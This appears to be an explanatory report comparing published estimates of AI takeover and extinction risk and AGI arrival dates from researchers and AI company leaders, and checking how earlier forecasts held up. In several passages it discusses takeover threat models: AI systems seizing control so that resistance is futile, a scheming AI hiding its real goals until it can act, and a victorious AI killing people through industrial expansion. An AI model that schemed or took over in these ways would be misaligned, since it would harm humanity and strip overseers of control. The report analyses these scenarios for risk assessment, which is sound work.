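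Christiano said there was a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. According to *Driverless* (Wells, 2026), he meant that AI systems would pursue goals and "call the shots" as humans do today, and that anyone who tried to stop them would achieve nothing, "as if you or me was trying to stop the US military". He thought it reasonably likely that many people would die, but he considered a takeover the end of human self-determination even if everyone survived.

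The podcast *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026) came out on 16 November. In it, Christiano spoke as a private citizen, not for OpenAI. The podcast and the lectures together contain four estimates.

| Event | Period | Condition | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI takeover | One year | None stated | "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk" |
| AI takeover | One year | Developers go full speed ahead, without precautions that slow them much | "significantly more than a 10% risk" |
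| Superintelligence | One year | Development continues on its current path without slowing | "maybe a 1/3 chance" |
| AI takeover | Three years | Developers build AI as quickly as possible | "something like a coin flip" |

The first estimate is a choice between two orders of magnitude, so "about 10%" already makes it sound more exact than it was.

The press widely reported the last estimate as 50% over three years, which is a fair reading but combines two statements. The fullest version of the coin-flip sentence, in Wilkins (2026), *OpenAI Board Member Warns Public They Could Be “Dead or Enslaved”*, gives no time period. In it, Christiano was describing what would happen if developers chose to build AI "as quickly as we can" and by the easiest route. The three years come from his opening statement, and Wells, who reported on the lectures, connects the two statements. Wells adds that Christiano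 hopes governments will slow AI down and thereby lower the risk, but that he considers it exceptionally high even in that case.

Other accounts changed the period or the condition. EconoTimes' *Christiano Puts Three-Year AI Takeover Odds Near 50% if Labs Fail* (2026) makes the estimate depend on AI companies failing to take "proactive steps". This is a different assumption, because a company could take plenty of steps and still build AI nearly as fast as it can. Wilkins opens by saying a coin toss "may be the best odds we get" over "the next year or so", which cuts the period by more than half and turns Christiano's estimate for reckless development into a best case. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, keeps the condition but leaves out the period. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*,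 keeps the one-year and three-year statements apart.

Wilkins also attributes to Christiano a "maybe 20 percent" chance that within a year AI misalignment stops people from living normally, because they are dead, enslaved or affected by collateral damage. Wilkins presents this as a continuation of the lecture but gives no separate source. Even if the quotation is accurate, it doesn't necessarily conflict with the 10%, since AI could do a lot of collateral damage without taking over.

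Christiano made headlines by saying that "for most people in this room, the most likely reason they will die" is an AI accident. The statement has no deadline, although Wilkins turns it into a prediction about the coming months. It also implies a lower probability than it seems to. Cancer causes roughly a quarter of deaths in Canada. If AI accidents killed 20% of the audience, and a quarter of the other 80% died of cancer, the two causes would be equal. Anyone who puts their lifetime risk from AI above about 20% could therefore agree with Christiano.

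His numbers fit together reasonably well. With a constant yearly risk, a 50% chance over three years means a yearly risk of

$$1 - 0.5^{1/3} \approx 0.21$$

or 21%, which is in line with "significantly more" than 10% for the first year at full speed. If all of that first-year risk came from superintelligence, which has a one-in-three chance of arriving, AI would take over in about 60% of the cases in which it arrived (0.21 / 0.33). Christiano did say it was "quite likely" that people would lose control at some point during a rapid intelligence explosion.

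Christiano's estimate of the total risk has almost certainly risen since 2023, but it is unclear how much his views have changed. His estimate for the next year alone is now almost half of the 22% he once gave for a takeover at any time, and he thinks much of the three-year risk comes after the first year. But his estimate for a world that takes few precautions was about 50% in both 2023 and 2026, although he worded the conditions differently. He may have changed his view of how soon the danger will come, and of how much people will do about it, more than his view of how hard AI is to control. Mowshowitz writes that Christiano might have described much the same world in 2016, except for the timing.

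Constantin lists some of the evidence that changed Christiano's view, including METR's finding about faster research at Anthropic and hundreds of mathematical results that AI systems at OpenAI and Anthropic produced in about a month. He doesn't think developers can count on slowing down once the danger is obvious, because their security is too weak to prevent someone from stealing their models or methods and carrying on. He wants them to stop improving their training algorithms now, until they have fixed their security, which he thinks could take six to twelve months. He admits that few people share this view.

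### From takeover to extinction

Christiano's 2026 estimates are about takeover, and a separate conditional probability is needed to get from there to extinction. Two researchers at Redwood Research supply the parts. Buck Shlegeris's 35%, from the 2026 discussion of the summit survey, is the chance of an AI takeover within ten years. Ryan Greenblatt estimated what would follow in Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, published in the fall of 2025. He gave about a 25% chance of human extinction if misaligned AI takes over. Shlegeris has said that he mostly agrees with those notes, so it is reasonable to combine the two:

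$$0.35 \times 0.25 = 0.0875$$

or about 9%.

Shlegeris's estimate covers a takeover within ten years, while Greenblatt's counts any extinction that a takeover causes within the next 300 years. Someone who accepts both therefore gives a 9% chance to a takeover by 2036 that leads to extinction by about 2336 at the latest, not to extinction by 2036. Greenblatt expects most of the deaths to come within a few years, but thinks the last survivors could live much longer. The 9% leaves out takeovers after 2036 and any extinction that AI causes without taking over.

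Greenblatt reached 25% by considering why an AI with complete power would kill people. His largest concern is that AI-run industry would grow until it made the Earth uninhabitable. But keeping humans alive would probably take less than a billionth of the resources the AI could eventually use, so even a tiny reason to spare them might be enough. The AI might care about people slightly, or some other party might reward it for keeping them alive. Greenblatt thinks there is an 85% chance of such a motive and a 20% chance that it wouldn't be enough, which gives a roughly 70% chance that the AI has a motive strong enough to spare people (0.85 × 0.80 = 0.68).

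After allowing for stronger motives and for AI that doesn't want rapid growth, he estimates a 15% chance of extinction from industrial expansion. He adds about 4% for AI that actively wants to kill people and 5% for a takeover that itself kills everyone, for a total of about 25%. In the other 75% of cases, he expects around 35% of people to die. Overall, about half of the people alive at the time would die (0.25 + 0.75 × 0.35 ≈ 0.51).

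The 85% is the weakest part of Greenblatt's estimate. A reader of Greenblatt's notes put the chance that AI would have even a slight reason to keep people alive at no more than 10–15%. The reader argued that developers who made an AI really care about humans would have solved most of the alignment problem, and that such an AI probably wouldn't have taken over. Greenblatt's estimate in effect assumes that developers will partly succeed in making AI care about humans.

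Levin, in *John Clark Levin's Shortform*, also expects more deaths, for a different reason. Levin thinks industrial growth is unlikely to kill people passively because they would fight back, so a takeover would probably cause either relatively few deaths or extinction. Levin gives a 29% chance that superintelligence kills everyone or leaves only a tiny remnant in zoo-like conditions, an 8% chance that it kills between 1% and 99% of people, and a 63% chance that it kills fewer than 1%. Levin also says that a takeover would kill about 89% of people on average. These figures are consistent if the first two outcomes are the takeovers, in which case 29 out of every 37 takeovers (78%) end in extinction or near-extinction.

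Replacing Greenblatt's 25% with 78% would raise the estimated chance of extinction from 9% to 27%. Two people who agree about the chance of a takeover can therefore differ by a factor of three about extinction. Greenblatt doesn't think the difference should change anyone's plans much, because a takeover would leave humanity powerless and probably make the future far worse in either case.

### High estimates

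*AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios* collects risk statements by well-known researchers. It is part of the online material for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. The figures it quotes for Hinton, his Turing Award co-recipient Yoshua Bengio, and Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks date from 2023 and 2024, before most of the progress that alarmed Christiano.

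| Person | Date | Event | Period | Condition | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hendrycks | 2023 | "p(doom)", not defined | None | None stated | Over 80% |
| Hinton | April 2024 | "the existential threat" | None | None stated | Over 50% |
| Hinton | By August 2025 | AI wipes out humanity | 20 years | None stated | 10% |
| Bengio | 2023 | AI "turns out catastrophic" | None | None stated | About 20% |
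| Yudkowsky and co-authors | August 2025 | Human extinction | None | Researchers build superintelligence with anything like current methods | The "expected outcome", without a percentage |

Only Hinton's 10% estimate has both a clear event and a deadline. Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues (2025) quote it in *The Problem*, an introduction to extinction risk co-written by Yudkowsky, alongside Hinton's other estimate of over 50%. The two may be consistent, since the higher one has no deadline and Hinton offered the lower one as what he would say if he were advising governments. He may have adjusted the lower one for the opinions of people who worry less. The journalist Shivaune Field (2026) reports in *‘Sock puppets’* that Hinton said at the 2026 lectures that superintelligence was closer than he had ever believed and that nobody knows how to keep it under control. Field quotes no new estimate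 from him.

Hendrycks's risk estimate was about 80% in 2023, and he said it had been about 20% two years earlier. Since estimates can change this much in two years, a figure from 2023 may not reflect someone's current view.

Yudkowsky, probably the best-known pessimist, gives no percentage in *The Problem*. He and his co-authors expect human extinction if researchers build superintelligence with anything like the field's current understanding, but they think a sufficiently aggressive policy response could prevent it. Their overall estimate of the risk therefore depends on how likely they think such a response is. Hinton once described Yudkowsky as 99.999% confident about the danger. *If Anyone Builds It* corrects this and calls that figure "an insane degree of confidence".

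Some high estimates depend largely on disasters other than a takeover. Andrew Critch, another AI safety researcher, has given an 85% chance of human extinction over about 25 years. He attributes 35 percentage points to loss of control over AI and the other 50 to what he calls industrial dehumanization, which he expects to be caused by people who want AI to replace humanity. His total is slightly above Hendrycks's P(doom), but his figure for loss of control alone is far below it.

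### Low estimates

Some alignment researchers give much lower numbers. Rohin Shah's revised calculation, made in response to Carlsmith's 2021 report, put the chance of a catastrophe by 2070 at about 4%. Joshua Achiam, who has worked on safety at OpenAI, apparently thinks misaligned AGI has about a one-in-a-million chance of killing all humans by 2032. That is how a researcher who questioned him on a forum understood his view.

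That number is less informative than it looks. The questioner could think of four beliefs that might lie behind it:

- AGI won't exist by 2032.
- AGI will exist, but not AI so far beyond humans that it could take over.
- Misalignment will cause problems, but nothing as bad as a takeover.
- AI could take over, but wouldn't kill everyone.

Someone who held only the first belief might be as worried about the 2040s as Hendrycks is. To find out whether Achiam held only that belief, the questioner also asked for the chance of a violent takeover if AGI arrived by 2032.

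In an interview several years before the 2023 post, Christiano argued for starting with a low estimate. He reasoned that there can't be many things that each reduce the expected value of the future by 10%. If there were fifty, and their effects multiplied, only 0.5% of the value would be left (0.9⁵⁰ ≈ 0.005). So one should doubt that any particular technology is that dangerous before looking at the details. People will also try to make AI do what they want, which is another reason to start with optimism and then see whether the arguments for doom outweigh it.

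The argument shows that large dangers must be rare, but it doesn't rule out AI being one of them, and Christiano evidently came to think it is.

The optimists interviewed in the same series also expected to understand the problem better once powerful AI existed, and expected ordinary machine-learning researchers to work on it as the evidence grew. Their low estimates depended partly on having enough time for this. The philosopher William MacAskill has given 1–40% as an example of a "high, but not extremely high" risk of takeover. He thinks the right response is to try many measures that each help a little.

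### Whether to state a P(doom) at all

Yudkowsky objects to the term P(doom), which many people assume he invented. In 2008 he advised against turning intuitions into probabilities without some numerical method, because "numbers should come from numbers". He has since said that forcing his intuitions about AI into numbers may distort his thinking. He would rather ask people for "the minimum necessary and sufficient policy" they believe would prevent extinction, since the answer shows how they think the world works.

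In a footnote, *If Anyone Builds It* adds the practical objection that a single probability hides whether someone thinks the world can't prevent a catastrophe or can but won't. It calls giving a single probability defeatist and recommends giving a separate one for each response that society might choose.

| | Chance of a strong response | Risk with a strong response | Risk without one | P(doom) |
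|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person A | 10% | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Person B | 10% | 5% | 88% | about 80% |

If the chance of a strong response rose to 50%, Person A's P(doom) would still be 80%, while Person B's would fall to about 47%, so only B has reason to campaign for a treaty. According to the footnote, if most worried people are like B but everyone takes them to be like A, their high estimates could discourage the response that would reduce the risk.

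The footnote also criticizes people in Silicon Valley for trading the numbers "a bit like baseball cards". It argues that even a 5% chance of killing everyone would more than justify shutting down the whole field, and that debating whether the risk is 20% or 60% therefore distracts from deciding what to do.

Shlegeris has a different complaint, that people use P(doom) for several events with quite different probabilities. Christiano's 2023 figures illustrate this. In 2023 an interviewer asked Victoria Krakovna, a researcher at Google DeepMind, how likely she herself was to die from AI before 2100. She said "like 20 percent or something", and *If Anyone Builds It* lists this alongside estimates for the whole of humanity.

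Shlegeris thinks researchers should keep giving numbers but say which event each number refers to. Shlegeris considers "What's your P(AI takeover)?" a perfectly reasonable question, and people who work on preventing a takeover need rough answers to it. The most useful numbers are conditional, such as the probability of a takeover if AI systems are scheming (hiding their real goals while they wait for a chance to act on them), if they aren't, or if the leading company is responsible and three years ahead of its rivals. Researchers need some view on these probabilities to choose between projects, because a project that helps in one of these situations may be useless in another.

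A safety measure might lower the risk from 50% to 40% if a careful company is in the lead, but only from 80% to 79% if a reckless one is. Whether the measure is worth funding depends mostly on how likely a careful company is to be in the lead. A planner who won't give even a rough probability for that still has to guess, and nobody can check an unstated guess.

Critics of Yudkowsky's alternative asked whose policy he means, since a treaty, a national regulation and a company rule are very different. Several policies might also be enough together even if none would be enough alone. Shlegeris pointed out that "prevent extinction" treats safety as all or nothing, when a real policy might leave a risk of 10% or 1%. Another participant found this pedantic, because someone who asks how to fix a door wants to hear about the broken hinge, not the probability that a new one will work. That comparison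 supports Yudkowsky only if people understand AI risk about as well as they understand doors, which seems implausible.

Giving several estimates also lets others check whether they are consistent. Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, gave a P(doom) of about 12% and a chance of at least 9% that humans are extinct by 2050. If the second event is part of the first, extinction by 2050 accounts for at least three-quarters of his P(doom) (9 / 12). A listener thought this share was far too large, since it leaves very little for takeovers that people survive or for disasters after 2050. In Christiano's 2023 estimates, most humans die within ten years of powerful AI in at most 43% of irreversibly damaged futures (20 / 46). The listener, whose own P(doom) was about 60%, expected Buterin to raise the 12% on reflection.

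## Dates and risks stated by people in the AI industry

Heads of AI companies often name a date for AGI but rarely give a probability. Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind and now Google DeepMind's chief AGI scientist, is one of the few who do. According to Digg's *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot*, he said on 25 November 2026 that the chance of "Minimal AGI" before 2028 was over 50%, and provisionally estimated it at 65%.

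### What Legg means by minimal AGI

Legg helped coin the term AGI when a former colleague, Ben Goertzel, wanted a name for the old ambition of building machines that can do many different things. Legg suggested including the word "general", and he meant the term to name a field of study. Other people soon started asking when AGI would arrive, which is hard to answer without a definition. In Google DeepMind's podcast episode *The Arrival of AGI with Shane Legg (co-founder of DeepMind)* (2025), he grants that not defining the term may have been a mistake.

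He now defines minimal AGI as an AI that can do at least "the kinds of cognitive things people can typically do". Under a lower standard, a system could qualify despite failing at things almost anyone can do, while many people would fail to meet a much higher one.

Legg's test for minimal AGI has two stages. The AI first takes a large collection of tasks, perhaps thousands, for which the testers know how well people typically do. If it does worse than that on any task, it isn't minimal AGI. If it passes them all, a team gets a month or more to look for a cognitive task that people can typically do and the AI can't, using any method it likes, including looking inside the system. If the team finds no such task, Legg would say that for practical purposes minimal AGI has arrived.

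This standard requires only modest skill, but in every area. An AI that discovers new mathematics would not meet it if it couldn't count the lines meeting at a point in a diagram. Legg named that among AI's weaknesses in December 2025, along with trouble learning on the job over weeks or months the way a new employee does. In early 2026, when people on X were calling the latest coding tools AGI, Todd came to a similar conclusion in *Do we already have AGI?*, finding AI superhuman at some cognitive tasks and worse than almost everyone at others. Constantin (2026) reports in *Google DeepMind launches the DeepMind Institute* that Legg said in September 2026 that it was premature to declare AGI achieved.

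Legg ranks full AGI above minimal AGI and defines it as AI that can do everything human minds can do, including inventing new theories in physics and composing great symphonies. In December 2025 he expected it three to six years after minimal AGI. He has repeatedly tried to define superintelligence, the level beyond full AGI, but no definition has satisfied him.

Legg's minimal AGI is a much easier target than AGI as LEAP defines it. LEAP's experts had to imagine AI that beats the 90th-percentile professional in every desk job, while Legg compares AI with a typical person and sets no limit on cost. This difference must explain some of the gap between his date and the experts' 2050.

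### The forecast Legg made in 2009

At the end of 2009, before his company existed, Legg wrote in *Tick, tock, tick, tock… BING* that for ten years he had been predicting roughly human-level AGI in 2025. His more precise estimate had a mode of about 2025 and a mean of 2028. The mean was later because he saw a real chance that AGI would arrive in the 2030s. His 90% range ran from 2018 to 2036.

He later explained the reasoning to Patel, in *Shane Legg (DeepMind Founder)*. Around 2001 he read Ray Kurzweil's *The Age of Spiritual Machines* and concluded that computing power and the world's stock of data would both grow exponentially for decades. He reasoned that algorithms able to use huge amounts of computing power and data would become increasingly valuable, so people would probably find them. Better algorithms would then attract more investment in computing and data. Legg worked out that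 in the 2020s developers could train a model on more data than a person takes in over a lifetime, and he expected big things to follow.

In the December 2025 podcast the host praised him for having stayed "incredibly consistent" at even odds by 2028, and Legg agreed, pointing to the 2009 post. The post doesn't quite give that forecast, since 2028 was his mean. At the end of 2011 he restated the prediction as a log-normal distribution (a right-skewed curve) with a mode of 2025 and a mean of 2028, assuming nothing like a nuclear war. That is enough to work out the median. If all three are measured in years from the date of the forecast,

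$$\text{median} = \left(\text{mode} \times \text{mean}^2\right)^{1/3} = \left(13 \times 16^2\right)^{1/3} \approx 14.9$$

which is about the end of 2026.

On this curve, AGI had roughly a 57% chance of arriving in the sixteen years before 2028. Legg now gives a similar figure, 65%, for the thirteen months left before 2028. Someone who had kept the 2011 curve and learned only that AGI hadn't arrived by late November 2026 would give about 15%. (A log-normal curve of this shape puts just under 8% of its probability in those thirteen months, out of the 50% that remains.) Legg's date has hardly moved, but he is far more confident about the near future than his old forecast alone would justify, and the difference has to come from what he has seen AI do in the meantime.

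Legg's answers also depended on how people asked. In a 2011 interview he gave human-level AI a 10% chance by 2018, 50% by 2028 and 90% by 2050. The curve he published that December reaches 90% around 2036, about 14 years earlier than in the interview.

His latest estimate raises the probability from 50% to a provisional 65% and apparently also gives AGI a year less to arrive. In 2023 he joked to Patel that someone would tell him in 2029 that he'd been wrong, and protested that he had only said 50%. This suggests that "by 2028" included all of 2028, while his new deadline, "before 2028", excludes that year.

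Legg's definition of AGI may also have changed. In 2009 he wrote of "roughly human level" AGI. In *No Virginia AGI is not imminent* (2024), Marcus objected to a definition Legg had posted on X, which required "better than typical human performance on virtually all cognitive tasks". Marcus considered this a subtle redefinition that dramatically moved the goal posts from what the two had discussed publicly the year before. However, the definition Legg gave Patel in 2023 is very close to the one he uses now and already included the search for counterexamples. The 2009 wording is too loose to tell whether the standard has risen or fallen since then.

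### Hassabis and "two to three years"

Demis Hassabis, another of DeepMind's founders, gave an interview to The Wall Street Journal's magazine in October 2026. Kanchwala's *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years* quotes him as saying "It's soon" and "I'm updating nearer and nearer", but only paraphrases the range that made the headlines, two to three years.

Hassabis uses "AGI" to mean a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities, which is more demanding than Legg's minimal AGI. He has proposed an "Einstein Test", in which developers train an AI only on knowledge up to 1911 and see whether it can work out general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. Legg uses Einstein as an example of what minimal AGI would not have to match. So although both men seem to predict AGI around 2028, Hassabis means something much closer to Legg's full AGI, which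 would arrive in the early 2030s according to Legg's podcast answers.

*从“三到五年”到“两到三年”，哈萨比斯预测通用人工智能将更快出现* (2026), from the Chinese news site 澎湃新闻 (The Paper), tracks Hassabis's forecasts through the year. In April he thought AGI was very likely within five years. In June, at Stanford's business school, he said three to five years, give or take at most one year. In October he said two to three years. The four months between the last two forecasts account for some of the change, but the middle of his range also moved fourteen months earlier, from June 2030 to April 2029. October's range still fits inside June's, which ran from 2028 to 2032 with the extra year on either side. Kanchwala adds that other outlets report longer ranges from early 2026, so the starting point is disputed.

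Hassabis gave no probability, so recording his range as "Hassabis, October 2026, median 2029" could misstate his forecast. People use ranges like this in several ways. For example, three speakers could all say "two to three years" in October 2026 and mean different things.

| What the speaker means | Chance before October 2028 | Chance from October 2028 to October 2029 | Chance per year after that | Median |
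|---|---|---|---|---|
| "I'm nearly sure it will come in that window" | 10% | 80% | 5% | April 2029 |
| "That's the likeliest time, but it could slip" | 10% | 25% | 10% | April 2031 |
| "It could come as soon as that" | 5% | 10% | 5% | October 2036 |

A median of 2029 is correct only for the first speaker. The press has already used more than one of these readings. Kanchwala writes that Hassabis "now expects" AGI within the range. 24matins' *Demis Hassabis prévoit l’arrivée de l’AGI dès 2028* (2026) says in its headline that he forecasts AGI "as early as 2028", but the article reports him saying that it *could* appear by 2028 or even 2029. The table entry would also omit the definition of AGI, including the Einstein Test.

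Hassabis at least said "probably" when his range was still three to five years. *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on what's still needed*, a forum discussion of that statement, raises a sensible objection. He had just described research breakthroughs that were still missing, and he didn't seem sure that he knew them all. It is hard to see how anyone could predict, to within two years, when discoveries they can't yet name will happen. One answer is that AI research has overcome many obstacles that nobody knew in advance how to solve, so a forecaster can extrapolate the general pace without a plan for each. That would justify an early median, but hardly such a narrow range. The launch essay of the DeepMind Institute, a forum for writing on AGI that Hassabis and Legg help to direct, makes the same argument in vaguer terms, saying that AI still fails at some basic tasks but that those gaps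 should close "soon".

### Amodei, Altman and Musk

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, avoids the term AGI and writes about "powerful AI". His 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* defines this as AI that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields and can work by itself for days or weeks on anything a person could do at a computer. In January 2026, he wrote in *The Adolescence of Technology* that it "could be as little as 1–2 years away" but might also be considerably further off. On Patel's podcast the following month, he said he was about 90% confident it would arrive within ten years and had a hunch, which he put at roughly 50/50, that it would take one to three. That implies roughly even odds by early 2029.

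Amodei's earlier forecasts gave similar intervals for easier milestones. When Patel asked him about human-level AI in 2023, he began with "It depends on the thresholds" and said that AI which could pass for a well-educated person in an hour's conversation might be two or three years away. A commenter on *The case for AGI by 2030* quotes this answer to correct a cruder summary of his views. At Davos in January 2025, according to Kanchwala's second-hand account, he again said two to three years, this time for AI "better than almost all humans at almost all tasks". That milestone is much harder, so the repeated interval does not show that his date had slipped.

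OpenAI's charter defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote in January 2025 that OpenAI was "now confident we know how to build AGI", but gave no date. That October he announced two internal goals, an AI that works like a research intern by September 2026 and a true automated AI researcher by March 2028, and said that OpenAI might totally fail to meet them. A company can set a goal that it thinks it has a 30% chance of reaching, so neither date shows what Altman expects. At a summit in India in February 2026, he said that OpenAI may be only a couple of years from early versions of true superintelligence, and that if this was right, more of the world's intellectual capacity could sit inside data centers than outside them by the end of 2028.

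Elon Musk, who runs xAI, said at Davos in January 2026 that AI might be smarter than any human by the end of that year, and would be "no later than next year" (2027). He expected AI to be smarter than all of humanity together by about 2030 or 2031. Musk gave no test for "smarter", so it is unclear whether an AI that is far better than people at mathematics but worse at running a kitchen would meet his forecast.

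### Longer forecasts from inside the industry

Ege Erdil works at the same company as Legg and Hassabis but expects slower progress, with a median of 2040 for full automation. In 2025 his median for automating all remote work was around 2045, so his forecast has probably moved earlier too, though the two milestones differ.

Erdil expects long timelines partly because of limits on computing power. AI gained its main abilities over a decade in which developers enormously increased the computing power behind their largest models. They can't repeat that increase many times, because the next few rounds would take a noticeable share of the world economy. If AI still needs several more abilities as major as these to do human-level work, and each takes as much extra computing power as the last, progress has to slow down before AI gets there. The argument is weaker if researchers can replace computing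 power with better methods. METR's findings at Anthropic suggest this may be happening, though Erdil doubts the speed-up will last.

Erdil's 20% for an intelligence explosion before 2029 and Legg's 65% sound like opposite views, but one person could hold both. Suppose minimal AGI has to come before any intelligence explosion. Someone who accepts both numbers then has to believe that if minimal AGI arrives before 2028, the chance of an explosion before 2029 is at most

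$$\frac{0.20}{0.65} \approx 0.31$$

or 31%. Legg might well agree with that. He told Patel in 2023 that research often runs into unexpected problems, and he expects years to pass between minimal and full AGI. Erdil's real disagreement is with Kokotajlo.

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, is the best-known sceptic in the industry. He was Meta's chief AI scientist until the end of 2025, when he left to start a company. He thinks language models will never reach human level, however large developers make them. His company is building systems that learn, largely from video, how the physical world behaves, so that they can predict the results of actions and plan.

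LeCun's dates are less extreme than his reputation suggests. In October 2024 he said human-level AI would take "several years if not a decade". Altman had just written that superintelligence was possible in "a few thousand days", and LeCun remarked that this came to six or nine years, so the two didn't disagree. (From September 2024, 2,000 days end in March 2030 and 3,000 in December 2032.) LeCun added that his own distribution had a long tail, because AI progress nearly always takes longer than people expect. The two still differed about the method and about what would arrive, since superintelligence is well beyond human level.

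| Speaker | Date | Milestone | Forecast | Probability given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Musk | January 2026 | AI smarter than any human | "might" by the end of 2026, "no later than" 2027 | None |
| Altman | February 2026 | Early versions of superintelligence | "may be" a couple of years away | None |
| Amodei | February 2026 | "Powerful AI" | Within one to three years | About 50% |
| Hassabis | October 2026 | The full range of human cognitive abilities | Two to three years, as paraphrased | None |
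| Legg | November 2026 | Minimal AGI | Before 2028 | Over 50%, provisionally 65% |
| Erdil | November 2026 | Full automation | By 2040 | 50% |
| LeCun | October 2024 | Human-level AI | "several years if not a decade" | None |

### What company leaders say about the risk

Company leaders are vaguer about risk than about dates.

| Speaker | Date | Event | Period | Condition | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
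| Legg | 2011 | Human extinction | Within a year of something like human-level AI | AI "badly done" | "Maybe 5%, maybe 50%" |
| Musk | March 2024 | AI ends humanity | None | None stated | About 10% or 20% |
| Pichai | June 2025 | "p(doom)" | None | None stated | "pretty high", without a number |
| Hassabis | July 2025 | "p(doom)" | None | None stated | "non-zero", without a number |
| Amodei | September 2025 | Things go "really, really badly" | None | None stated | 25% |
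| LeCun | By 2024 | AI wipes out humanity | None | None stated | Below 0.01% |

At an event held by the news company Axios, Amodei said there was a 25% chance of things going really, really badly. The Forecasting Research Institute listed this figure as a chance of human extinction within a few decades, but he mentioned neither extinction nor a deadline. A permanent dictatorship that ran on AI would presumably also count as things going really badly, so his figure for extinction could be a good deal lower.

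Sundar Pichai, who runs Google, told the podcaster Lex Fridman that the underlying risk from AI was pretty high, but that he was optimistic because the more dangerous AI looks, the more people will work together to prevent a disaster. In effect he has two probabilities of disaster, one if people do little and a much lower one if they respond as he expects, but he gave no number for either. His optimism depends on the danger becoming visible in time, and Carlsmith and Soares disagree about whether it will.

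Legg's 2011 answer is the oldest in the table and the only one that specifies a time period. He thought nobody had a good estimate, and that a clumsy AI project was more likely to get rid of people efficiently than to make them suffer for long. He still ranked AI as his number one risk for the century, with an engineered pathogen close behind. Hassabis has recently been more concrete about smaller disasters, and people will be able to check his forecast. Kanchwala cites a report that he warned in Dublin in October 2026 of a serious security incident within roughly two years unless governments and companies raise their safety standards.

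### How far to trust insiders

People who discount these statements usually do so because AI companies benefit financially from early dates. An AI company spends far more than most businesses before it earns anything back, and investors will pay more for a share of it if they think AGI is two years away rather than twenty. An early date also helps with hiring, since many researchers want to be there when AGI is built. These incentives can matter even if nobody lies. A chief executive who privately gives AGI a 40% chance by 2029 can say that it "could" come by then, and listeners will assume it is likely.

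Legg already held his date about a decade before DeepMind existed, so fundraising doesn't explain it. Talking about AGI then was more likely to hurt a career than help it. In the comments under his 2009 post, he wrote that most AGI researchers he knew kept the term out of their papers for fear that other academics would call them cranks.

Self-selection is harder to dismiss. People who expect AGI soon are the ones who start or join AGI companies, so a poll of founders would produce early dates even if none of them had to please investors. Carl Shulman, a researcher who writes about AI risk, raised a version of this under the same post. He argued that most people with similar knowledge didn't share Legg's forecast, so to be 90% sure that AGI would arrive between 2018 and 2036, Legg needed a good explanation of why they were wrong. He gave the example of Josh Tenenbaum, a cognitive scientist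 at MIT, who disagreed very strongly. Legg replied that the few people he knew who followed both neuroscience and machine learning gave roughly similar dates, but admitted that there was "quite likely a selection bias" in whom he had asked. He hoped Tenenbaum was right but didn't expect cognitive science to help much in building AGI. That may be a fair judgment of the field, but it doesn't really answer Shulman's objection, which was about the width of Legg's range.

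Sceptics have interests too. LeCun's company needs investors to believe that language models are a dead end. Some insiders also say things that don't obviously help to sell anything. Constantin reports that in September 2026 Amodei called for the industry to slow down its releases of the most advanced models, though not to pause them, and that Legg found the idea "worth considering". A cynic could answer that a slowdown benefits whoever is ahead, or that calling a product dangerous advertises its power. But if self-interest can explain any statement, it doesn't help much in judging which statements to believe.

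Insiders are worth listening to mainly because they see AI systems months before anyone else does. In 2026, for example, staff at Anthropic and OpenAI reported that research had sped up well before outside forecasters changed their predicted dates for AGI.

Inside knowledge probably improves forecasts only for the next year or so. A model that Google DeepMind has trained but not released is good evidence about what AI will do next summer, which is relevant to Legg's 65% for minimal AGI before 2028. It is much weaker evidence about whether the abilities still missing after that will take three years or fifteen, and Altman's and Musk's claims about superintelligence concern those later stages. Some people with inside knowledge also don't expect AGI soon, including Erdil, who works at Google DeepMind too.

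## How earlier forecasts have turned out

Nobody can yet score a forecast that AGI will arrive in 2033 or 2050. But many people who make such forecasts also predicted what AI would be able to do by 2025 or 2026, and some of those predictions can now be checked. In October 2026 Todd, a LEAP panelist, checked 18 months of forecasts by superforecasters, the public, AI experts, company leaders and himself.

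Todd found that almost everyone had underestimated how fast AI would progress. Superforecasters and the public were furthest off, while AI experts came closer but still underestimated it. Company leaders were a little too optimistic. Todd's rule of thumb is that what they expected in six months took between six and 18 months.

### Benchmarks, task length and revenue

| Question | Forecaster | Forecast | What happened |
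|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score | Todd | 32% by the end of 2026 | 40% by the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| FrontierMath score | Median LEAP expert | 75% by 2030 | As above |
| FrontierMath score | Median member of the public | 50% by 2030 | As above |
| LiveCodeBench Pro score (programming) | Todd | 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| METR 80% time horizon | Median LEAP expert | 3.4 hours by the end of 2026 | 3.1 hours by early May 2026 |
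| OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined annualized revenue | Superforecasters | $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |

FrontierMath is a set of math problems that might each take a doctoral student several days. According to *Calabi-Yau at 50* (2026), models solved 2% of them when it launched in December 2024, and people expected the score to stay below 5% for years. Todd's forecast of 32% was higher than most panelists', but models passed it within months. Murphy and colleagues report that only 23% of LEAP's experts expected a score of 90% or more by 2030.

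The time horizon here is the length of software task that AI completes 80% of the time. The Forecasting Research Institute asked panelists about it in spring 2026, when the record was 1.5 hours. To reach 3.4 hours by the end of December, the horizon would have to double about every 216 days, close to the historical rate of every 210 days. If it doubled every 135 days, the faster rate that Greenblatt saw in 2025, it would reach about 5.6 hours, compared with the six hours Todd had forecast.

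On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR listed a new Anthropic model at 3 hours and 6 minutes. That passed the public's median of three hours but fell slightly short of the experts' 3.4 and the superforecasters' 3.5. Todd writes that most people expected three hours and that AI got there in April, which is true only of the rounded figure.

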